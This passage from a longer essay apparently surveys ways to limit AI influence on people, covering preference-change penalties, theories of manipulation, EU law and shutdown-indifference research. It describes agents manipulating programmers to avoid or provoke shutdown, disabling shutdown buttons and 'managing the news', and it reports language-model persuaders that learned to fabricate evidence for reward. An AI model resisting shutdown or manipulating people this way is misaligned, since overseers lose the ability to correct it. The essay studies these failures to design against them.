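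maximize the expected task reward, subject to influence ≤ B

The difference appears when influence becomes very profitable. Return to the pandas, with a 55 percent chance that a user clicks the first panda post and then every later one. Compare a penalty of 4 clicks per changed user with a rule that at most 10 percent of users may change their opinion. Under that rule, the system can show pandas to about 18 percent of users and cats to everyone else. (These figures extend the earlier example and come from no published source.)

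| Posts per session | Expected clicks, cats | Expected clicks, pandas | Pandas after the penalty | Users changed under the penalty | Users changed under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.969 | 2.750 | 0.550 | none | 10% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 11.000 | 8.800 | 55% | 10% |

With short sessions the penalty does better, because it outweighs the clicks gained from any conversion, whereas under the limit the system converts as many users as it is allowed to. With long sessions, each converted user brings in enough clicks to outweigh the penalty, so under the penalty the system converts everyone it can, while the limit still holds conversions to 10 percent.

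The same weakness appears in work on repair budgets. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) notes that subtracting a fixed amount for overspending doesn't guarantee that a trained system will stay within budget. The system can overspend if the penalty is badly tuned, and it tries many over-budget plans while learning. If the budget limits influence and the system learns on live users, those plans change real people, which is a good reason to train in simulation first.

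A designer can also combine a penalty with indifference, which allows a much smaller penalty. With twenty posts, an ordinary objective needs a penalty of more than 18 clicks per changed user before the system prefers cats. An indifferent objective scores the panda posts at 1.222, and a penalty of about 0.4 is enough. This penalty barely rises as the session gets longer. Indifference removes the large gains by cutting the path from influence to reward, and a modest penalty can deal with the small gains that remain. The combination wouldn't help where the influential posts are also far better at the task.

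The strictest possible limit forbids any influence on people's preferences, even incidental influence. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define it by requiring that preferences develop with exactly the same probabilities as if the system did nothing. Under this limit, the system may maximize how satisfied people are at each moment. But in most of their examples the only policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing, and they point out that an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot may exist mainly to influence people.

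Their alternative lets a system change a person's preferences if the policy is "unambiguously desirable," meaning that it does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This standard is demanding. In their earlier example of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, his natural self objects to conspiracy content and his influenced self wants it, so inaction is again the only policy that passes. The standard therefore gives little guidance when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, which is when a designer would want it.

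### Limits drawn from people's preferences about change

Someone who wants to quit gambling may welcome a system that changes what she wants, while her neighbor may want the same system to leave his tastes alone, so no single limit on preference change will suit them both. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest basing the limits on each person's meta-preferences, or preferences about how a system may change them over time. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that satisfy their meta-preferences.

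They write four of these as formal constraints.

| Constraint | What the system must limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her urges, goals, identity and values | Σ γᵗ D_coh ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end | D_refl ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | The distance Δ between her preferences and a baseline | Σ Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every step |
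| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | Expected error never rises from one step to the next |

D_coh measures conflict, D_refl measures dissatisfaction, and each ε is the amount allowed. γ can give distant conflicts less weight. There is no formula yet for a fifth meta-preference, which is to keep a person's options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

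The reflective endorsement and bounded influence constraints have to work together. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences a person has at the end, so a system could satisfy it by turning her into someone who approves of what happened. Bounded influence limits how much the system can change her in this way.

Bounded influence comes closest of the four to a general limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the pupil with one taught by a human tutor, so that not everything she learns counts as a violation. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction.

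The formulas need more work. Δ measures the distance between average preferences under the system and under the baseline. If the average covers many users, a feed that moved half of them to the left and half equally far to the right would use none of its budget. The stricter rule in the 2024 paper would detect this because it compares the whole range of outcomes. Kanwal and Tran also describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump to just under the cap and forbid a slow drift slightly beyond it. The total also adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change, such as the woodworker's hobby, would use more of the budget every day.

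These problems could all be fixed, but nobody has tested the scheme. The paper contains no experiment and leaves open how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran derive their five meta-preferences from research on how preferences form, without asking any users for theirs. They present the five as one possible set and say that other choices could be defended.

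### Penalties in the training of language models

Recent training experiments with language models have mostly penalized or restricted particular ways of persuading people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) sets the goal of maximizing the change in a listener's belief while keeping an alignment score above a minimum. The system is still rewarded for having more influence, and the constraint applies only to the means.

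Two small models were trained to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. When the reward was for belief change, with no penalty for bad methods, the increase the smaller model produced in a skeptical juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

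Wei and colleagues then compared several remedies. The best balance came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on clean examples, and a penalty for misaligned strategies such as fabrication. The combination did better than any of these alone and brought the small models to a balance comparable with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training the models to recognize fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest persuaders. The same language model played the juror and labeled the prosecutors' strategies, so its blind spots could affect both the reward and the audit.

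These results suggest that a penalty can work as part of a larger training recipe, but they don't show that it would work alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that it would, since it found that filtering harmful conversations out of training sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Written instructions are a much weaker limit, since the model can ignore them. *CogManip* (2026) tested them on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Instructions that stressed compliance tended to reduce the more serious forms of manipulation, but instructions to reach a particular goal, such as steering the user toward one option, could push a model toward covert emotional control.

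A proposal closer to a penalty on influence itself would penalize what the listener experiences. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes rewarding a persuader according to readings of a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation, and suggests that a reading of how pressured the listener feels could serve as a penalty. So far this is only a suggestion. Because the readings are the simulated listener's reports about itself, the penalty would miss any pressure the simulation failed to register. It also would not penalize a change of mind that felt pleasant.

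## The case for judging how influence works

A chatbot might persuade a parent to vaccinate her child by explaining the evidence, or by inventing a neighbor whose child died. Suppose either method raises her confidence that the vaccine is safe from 0.2 to 0.9. A penalty on distance from a baseline penalizes the chatbot for a change of 0.7 in both cases, and an indifferent objective gives it no reward for the change in either case. On a third view, both designs are therefore based on the wrong quantity, and a designer has to look at the method of influence because teaching and manipulation can change a person equally.

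Wei and colleagues did this in a small way when they penalized their model prosecutors for fabricating evidence but still rewarded them for changing the juror's mind. Fabrication is an easy case. Philosophers have tried to say what manipulative methods have in common when nobody lies. One of their answers is also called indifference.

### Not caring whether the method reveals reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, sets out what he calls the indifference view of manipulation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, an earlier paper, had given it as a definition with two conditions. Someone acts manipulatively toward a person if and only if

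1. he aims for her to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about, and
2. he disregards whether the method shows her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator here is indifferent to the person's reasons. This is different from being indifferent to changes in her preferences, and a system can have one kind of indifference without the other.

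Klenk's manipulator may care a great deal about the result and plan his method with skill. Klenk used to call the view "carelessness" but dropped the word because it made people think of lazy manipulators. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he tells you is true, unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false.

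The view competes with two better-known ones, the first of which is that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk replies with an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He hides nothing, but he still seems to manipulate her. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a victim could make it disappear by noticing it, and governments might educate victims instead of restraining manipulators.

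Robert Noggle offers the other rival account, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, responds with the example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because good arguments win votes. The voters end up with well-founded beliefs, so she hasn't led them away from any ideal. Klenk still counts her as a manipulator because she chose the arguments only for their effectiveness. A sincere politician could have given an identical speech, so a transcript can't always show whether someone is manipulating.

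### What this implies for an indifferent recommender

Klenk looks at software's function because software has no intentions in the ordinary sense. If a website makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the design's function is to lock customers in, even if no single employee intended that.

Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm. Its function is to keep people watching, and nothing restricts how it does so. If an extremist video is likely to hold a viewer's attention, the algorithm offers it to her, whether or not the video gives her any reason to watch. He concludes that the algorithm's influence is manipulative, whatever its engineers intended.

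If the same algorithm had an indifferent objective, it could no longer gain by changing what the viewer likes. But it would still aim at her next click without regard to her reasons for clicking, so both of Klenk's conditions would hold. A misleading thumbnail that appeals to her existing tastes would earn its full reward, because its effect doesn't depend on changing them.

Klenk's account covers only influence that isn't accidental, so the change in her preferences has to be judged separately from the clicks. An indifferent recommender doesn't have the function of changing preferences. When panda posts convert 55 percent of its users, the conversion is a by-product, so it isn't manipulation on his account, even though the system got the clicks manipulatively.

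The cat posts in that example also fail Klenk's test, because the recommender chose them, like the panda posts, for the clicks they would bring. They fail under the ordinary, indifferent and averse objectives alike, because none of the three formulas contains a term for the viewer's reasons. Klenk's account therefore can't help a designer choose among those objectives, and implies that she should reward something else.

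The account allows teaching, which path-specific training and a penalty on belief change both obstruct. A tutor who picks an example because it shows her pupils why a theorem is true isn't manipulating them, however much their beliefs change.

### Objections to Klenk's account

One objection is that Klenk's definition covers far too much. Few sellers choose their words to reveal reasons to the buyer, and parents often use whatever works to get a small child to put on a coat. Klenk accepts that these people act manipulatively but denies that they always do wrong. He uses "manipulation" to name a kind of influence and leaves the question of when it is acceptable to a separate moral theory. This reply is consistent, but it makes the definition much less useful for writing rules. A rule against manipulation in Klenk's sense would forbid most advertising, so its author would need a further test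 to pick out the harmful cases. Klenk acknowledges as an open problem that his definition risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

Klenk looks only at the influencer, and critics might object that manipulation involves two people. Klenk thinks this is the right place to look because it puts the responsibility on the perpetrator. He later added a separate account of the victim, on which a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. For example, Othello kills his wife because Iago violated his right to honest treatment. If Iago had been a machine, Othello's beliefs would have had the same fault. Klenk can therefore hold that technology with no aims can leave people manipulated. A designer applying this account would have to decide which effects of a feed are unjust, and Klenk counts even trivial injustices.

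Klenk himself raises a third difficulty, which is that machines may be unable to meet his standard. Before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that most of them couldn't understand causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. Language models now produce reasons fluently, but that doesn't settle the matter, because his standard concerns why a system gives reasons. A model rewarded only for changing people's beliefs might learn to argue well because good arguments change people's beliefs, and it would then be in the position of Klenk's politician.

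To apply the test, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it showed people no reason to act. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders to be mindful. Under his definition, these are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if the reminders showed users no reason to meditate. Judging this requires evidence that outsiders rarely have, about the designers' motives or, for a trained system, about its reward.

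### Four axes of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the features used in existing definitions of manipulation into four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without settling on one definition. The table applies each axis to a recommender that has an indifferent objective and changes people's preferences incidentally.

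| Axis | What counts | Does incidental preference change meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing a person's behavior or mind raises the system's reward in training | No, though getting her to click does |
| Intent | The system acts as if it had planned how its behavior would serve its objective | No, though it may plan for the click |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Only in part, since she may not notice the change but the system isn't trying to cause it |
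| Harm | She would have been better off without the system's action | Sometimes |

A definition that requires all four features excludes incidental influence, even when that influence does serious damage. One based on harm alone can include it, but someone then has to decide what would have happened to the person without the influence, which is the baseline problem that penalties also face.

Intent is the hardest axis to apply here. Carroll and colleagues use it to separate systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so deliberately and systematically. A recommender that keeps choosing panda posts because they suit users' existing tastes, and keeps changing users' preferences as a result, fits neither description, because its influence is systematic but not deliberate.

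They suggest that the test in *Discovering Agents* could help measure intent. On that test, a system is pursuing an effect if it would change its behavior to keep getting the effect when the world worked differently. The cat-and-panda figures illustrate what such a test can detect, though the calculation comes from neither paper. Suppose panda posts stopped changing anyone's opinion.

| Objective | Chance of a click on the first panda post | Panda score now | Panda score if opinions no longer changed | Best choice then (cats score 0.969) |
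|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 2.000 | 0.660 | Cats |
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 2.750 | 1.161 | Pandas |
| Indifferent | 0.55 | 1.161 | 1.161 | Pandas |

In the first row the system would switch to cats, which is good evidence that it was showing pandas in order to change people. In the second row it would behave as before, so the test gives no evidence of intent, even though 58 percent of the system's reward comes from changed opinions. A regulator who relied on this test alone would treat the second system and the indifferent one alike.

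Klenk argues that manipulation need not be covert, but Carroll and colleagues disagree. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Klenk describes a marketing expert, Zaire, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Coercion is a poor name for this, since Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable option, and nobody has taken any option away from Zaire. Klenk seems to be right that manipulation doesn't have to be covert, though covertness makes it easier.

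Proponents' strongest argument against treating all intentional influence as manipulation uses the example of software that chooses the order of a pupil's math exercises. The software has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it didn't do so. The pupil may also have asked for this. Consent can therefore make influence acceptable without reducing it, but a limit on the amount of change doesn't take consent into account.

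### The legal test of objective or effect

The European Union's AI Act combines a test of means with a test of effects. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

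Because either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior is enough, a company can't defend itself merely by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines take the same position and extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example from their training data or because such techniques earn better ratings from human reviewers. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

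A causal diagram with no path from preferences to reward would therefore be a weak legal defense if the system used a manipulative technique and did serious harm. But incidental influence could easily escape the ban for other reasons. A recommender that shows people posts they already like may not be using a manipulative technique at all, and the word "purposefully" makes it harder to argue otherwise. A new fondness for pandas also doesn't impair anyone's decisions or cause significant harm.

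The final text of the ban also refers only to behavior, not preferences. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected to this in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, when the Act was still a draft, and wanted the ban to cover preferences explicitly. They pointed out that a system could distort someone's preferences now and the harmful behavior might follow much later, when it would be hard to connect the two.

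Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, sees a related gap for chatbots that people use for therapy. A chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent this kind. He also expects little from telling users that they are talking to a machine, because there is evidence that such labels can deepen their trust in it.

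### Developers' rules for their own models

Two large developers have written rules of this kind for their chatbots. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it was influencing them.

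These rules mainly restrict the means of influence, and they come close to Klenk's standard of revealing reasons. The constitution also addresses some effects. For example, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But the constitution sets no limit on how far a good argument may move a person's opinions.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on the model's aims. It prohibits the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. The rule restricts both aims and means, and like Anthropic's, it doesn't limit the amount of change. It applies poorly to incidental influence, because a model that shifts users' opinions as a by-product of answering their questions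 has no agenda.

Neither company's rules would stop a model from giving the same honest argument to a hundred million people and moving most of them toward the same view. Someone who worries about that would need to limit the amount of influence as well as judge how it works.

### Who decides which means are legitimate

A designer who sets rules for how an AI may influence people doesn't have to rank their preferences, but somebody still has to rank the methods of influence. Klenk leaves this largely open. He says the ideal of revealing reasons needs to be specified in more detail, and that finding out what it takes to reveal reasons would be a good start.

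In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) criticizes Noggle by showing an unwelcome result of leaving the decision to the influencer. Werner imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever their beliefs and feelings serve his interests. Noggle measures manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, so on his account Egon can lie and bully as much as he likes without manipulating anyone. Klenk's definition avoids this result because it doesn't refer to the influencer's ideals. But a company that decides for itself what counts as a good reason to keep scrolling is in a position similar to Egon's.

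Users could decide instead. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform might ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened. They admit that this would still require judgment. A platform that earns money from attention has a reason to ignore the answers, and some of people's wishes for their own future may be wrong to fulfil.

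Judging methods may still be easier than judging preferences. People who disagree about immigration can agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent crimes to win the argument. They will agree less about whether it may use a frightening but accurate photograph, and even less about how a feed should order posts. In one of Klenk's examples, a school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk counts this as manipulation, because the layout gives the pupils no reason to eat well. But the food has to go somewhere, and any other arrangement would also affect what they eat without giving them a reason. A recommender has the same problem, because it has to show posts in some order.

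## What shutdown research learned about indifferent agents

Shutdown is much simpler than ordering a feed because it has only two outcomes, but it raises the same problem about influence. An agent that earns reward by working usually earns less once someone switches it off, so it gains by preventing shutdown, and one way to do that is to change the mind of whoever controls the switch. Since 2010, researchers have been trying to remove this incentive by making agents indifferent to shutdown. They have succeeded in simple models, but the resulting agents also have no reason to do several things that people would want from them.

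### The compensating payment

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI value being blown up exactly as much as surviving. It might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, because disarming them would complicate its plan and gain it nothing.

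The designer doesn't need to understand the AI's goals to do this. She picks a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and wires it to the explosives. She then corrects the AI's utility in the worlds where the event happens:

corrected utility = original utility − average utility if the event happens + average utility if it doesn't

Both averages are over worlds with the same history up to the event. The correction makes the two averages equal, so the AI gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

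In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A normal utility function, U_N, rewards the task if the programmers don't press the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down if they do. The designer has to decide how much U_S should reward shutting down.

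Suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses, and that the programmers press half the time if the agent leaves them alone. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can talk them out of it, which lowers the chance of a press to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. The table gives the agent's expected utility. (The figures are an illustration. Soares and colleagues prove the general result.)

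| Payment for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Talk them out of pressing | Alarm them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth nothing to the agent, it does best by talking the programmers out of it. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does best by alarming them into it, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get itself switched off. If shutting down is worth 10, the agent values it as much as staying on, so manipulating the programmers takes effort and gains it nothing.

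Any compensation between 7.75 and 10.25 would work here, because the agent loses a whole unit by manipulating people. If it lost only a tenth of a unit, the compensation would have to be between 9.775 and 10.025. The less the agent loses by manipulating people, the closer the compensation has to be to exact equality. This is awkward because a more capable system would presumably find people easier to persuade.

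A fixed payment also goes out of date. An agent that wins the lottery halfway through its task suddenly has more to lose from a press. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for each first action, a:

payment(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

If somebody presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus this term. Each action then has the same expected total whether or not somebody presses the button. In the example, leaving the programmers alone scores 10 and either kind of manipulation scores 9, however it affects the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss on its task just to change that chance. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button.

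### What the payment leaves out

The same proof has an unwelcome consequence, which is that the agent won't accept any loss to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent about to start a construction project, for which it has to write the software that runs the heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would cost 0.01 units of work, while machines that kept going after a press would reduce U_S from 0 to −1,000. (These numbers are also an illustration.)

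| Machines | Utility if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Payment | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the whole loss of 1,000, so the agent saves its 0.01 and builds machines that nobody can stop. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, because the agent expects more compensation the worse it makes the outcome of a shutdown. For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite its own code won't retain its shutdown function. Armstrong warned in 2010 that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

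A better payment formula seems unlikely to fix this. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to do its task exactly as an ordinary agent would until somebody pressed the button, and an ordinary agent would save the 0.01. An agent that protects its button has to give up some performance on its task. Soares and colleagues point out that it should not protect the button "at all costs", because it might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. A designer who wants the button protected therefore has to decide how much performance the agent should give up, which is the kind of decision that indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

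The agent has no reason to keep the programmers well informed either. Suppose they are about to leave it running because they misread a test result. Correcting them would take a little time and would only change the chance that they press the button, which is worth nothing to the agent. It also has no reason to mention a loose wire behind the button, although Soares and colleagues would expect a corrigible agent to repair the button or at least report the fault.

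Indifference can create a new motive to interfere. The agent scores an action by its expected value in cases where the button isn't pressed, and it can affect which cases those are. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and give an example in which the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore scores building the arm at 10, and builds it.

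The reverse case is worse for people. If the programmers tend to press the shutdown button after something the agent counts as good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency, even though the design was meant to remove a reason for manipulating people.

### Causal indifference

The arm raises the agent's score by determining which coin tosses count. Causal indifference prevents this by scoring the agent as though something outside its control had set the button. Taylor, who developed the idea, described one way to build it and two ways it fails in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016).

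Imagine a hidden mechanism that very occasionally jams the button so that nobody can press it, and equally rarely pushes the button down by itself. The agent earns its normal utility only when the mechanism has jammed the button, and its shutdown utility only when the mechanism has pushed it. The rest of the time nothing it does affects its score. If both cases have equal weight, then apart from a constant factor

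score = ½ E[U_N | button forced to stay up] + ½ E[U_S | button forced down]

Pushing on the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to press it or to stop anyone else from pressing it. But the agent now has to prepare for both cases. Machines that obey the button score an average of (9.99 + 0)/2 = 4.995, and machines that ignore it average (10 − 1,000)/2 = −495, so the agent builds obedient ones. The arm also becomes pointless, because the coin still lands tails half the time when the button is jammed.

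*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar method to a robot that works at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges to be 18 or over, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 point for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to anyone else. It also loses a point for each ID it asks to see. Humans check 1 percent of the customers whose ID it didn't ask for, correct any mistakes, and deduct a point for each. Someone who looks underage has a one in three chance of being an adult. Counting the later drink, giving that person a wristband is worth about 0.99 points and withholding it is worth 0, so the robot gives wristbands to everyone.

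Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two fixes. The first makes the robot's reward for a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. This resembles the counterfactual reward functions that Everitt and colleagues tested with rocks and diamonds. The second, the causal method, counts only drinks for customers whose ID a human has checked. Either way, the robot gives wristbands to the people it believes are adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the first method is no use if people want the event to give them actual control. A shutdown button is one example, because the person pressing it wants the actual press to determine what the robot does.

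Causal indifference has its own failures. The agent acts as if the button's position did not depend on whether anyone tried to press it, because this is true in the rare cases that count toward its objective. It will therefore accept a bet that the button will go down without anyone touching it, even on terms that lose it money almost every time.

Taylor's other problem matters more for influence. Suppose that people try to press the button, find it jammed and attack the agent with bombs. The agent earns its normal utility in exactly those worlds where the button has jammed, so the bombs would lower its utility. It therefore has a reason to make sure that people don't resist after the button fails, perhaps by psychologically manipulating them. The agent is indifferent to the button, but not to what people do next, because its utility still depends on that.

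Some agents leave an off switch alone without any of these methods. Arbital describes work by Orseau and Armstrong on interruptible agents, which don't learn to stop people from interrupting them. A Q-learning agent is one example, because it values each situation by the best action available there, and an interruption doesn't change that estimate. A related method, SARSA, learns from the rewards that actually followed, so it may learn to avoid situations that tend to precede an interruption, although a simple change prevents this. Arbital attributes these results to a kind of blindness in the agents and doubts that a more general intelligence would share it. A recommender that can't represent changes in users' tastes is harmless in the same limited sense, since it can't plan to cause them.

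### Requiring the human to be vigilant

Neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to tell people what they need to know before they decide whether to press the shutdown button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) address this by setting a standard for the human as well as the agent. Their example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when she does.

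They require three things of such a system:

- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the human asks, and so does anything it has built.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever she would be better off with the system off, judging by what she can observe and how the system really behaves.
- Caution: shutting the system down doesn't leave her below a neutral level of utility on average.

In symbols, vigilance means that

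if E[U | what she observes] < E[U with shutdown | what she observes], she asks for shutdown

where U is the human's own utility, not the agent's reward. She may ask more often than necessary. Caution is there because a system could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed user would have to keep it running. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions leaves the human no worse off, on average, than the neutral level.

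Vigilance is a condition on what happens to the human, so a system can violate it without having an incentive to. Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifference fail. A system can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to request shutdown when she should. The manipulative action also scores slightly better for a reason unrelated to her request. Both indifferent agents manipulate her, however small the extra reward. They obey every instruction they receive, but she sometimes gives the wrong one, and her average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down. The panda posts that win by less than four thousandths of a click have the same structure.

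Carey and Everitt prove that indifferent agents meet the three conditions under certain assumptions, but one of these is that indifference will leave the human vigilant, which is what a designer would want to know. They suggest imposing the conditions directly as constraints, but they note that the system would need the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution exactly, and a designer who had that function could just tell the system to maximize it. In practice, the designer would have to approximate vigilance, for example by training the system to explain the consequences of its plans or by having AI advisers debate them.

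Even exact vigilance would allow a good deal of influence, because the requirement protects only the person's decision about shutdown. The system could still change her mood or her preferences about everything else. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. She is better off with the system running, so she makes no mistake by leaving it on. A system could also manipulate someone into being vigilant, if it did enough good to make up for the manipulation.

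Nayebi (2025) also departs from pure indifference, by ranking explicit safety terms strictly above the task. The task matters only when choosing between actions that score equally on safety, so no amount of task success can make up for a disabled button. Unlike an indifferent agent, this agent has a reason to protect the button, but the designer has to write down what to protect.

### Why Thornley looks for a simpler condition

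In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) thinks it is worth trying to train agents to be averse to resisting shutdown, but expects that this may fail because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, a chatbot is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. The agent would have to learn that distinction from its training, and nobody can yet check that it has learned it correctly.

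Thornley prefers a condition that is simple enough to train into an agent. The agent should have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, where a life is the agent's operation from start to shutdown. He defines having no preference by behavior, as choosing at random between the options.

This lack of preference differs from the equality that the compensation creates. If two options are exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, and Thornley calls this balance a knife edge. But a person can have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants the agent's lack of preference between long and short lives to persist after any improvement to either.

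He argues that a competent agent of this kind would be neutral: it would never give anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. In his example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
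| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Resistance uses up resources, so allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both columns, and the agent allows it. The designer doesn't have to define manipulation or give the agent good values. Thornley and his coauthors have trained simple agents to choose at random between lengths by reducing their reward when they repeatedly pick the same one. This is encouraging, but those agents are much simpler than a system that could persuade people not to shut it down.

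The argument works only if the agent gives something up by resisting shutdown, and Thornley describes cases where it doesn't. The paperclip agent might put its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. It would then block the button by accident and lose nothing. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

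Neutrality also doesn't determine whether an agent will resist shutdown when surviving would be evidence of its own power. Suppose an agent that resists and survives can expect to make 10 paperclips in total instead of 2. Resisting now looks better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so neither choice is better in both cases. Thornley expects this to matter little, because surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

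Thornley also recommends making resistance less attractive to the agent, for example by training in some aversion to it after all. Even a weak and patchy aversion would make resisting slightly worse for the agent for every length of time it might run before shutdown, so neutrality would rule out resistance in more cases. His proposal therefore resembles combining an indifferent objective with a small penalty for influence.

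### From a button to a person's preferences

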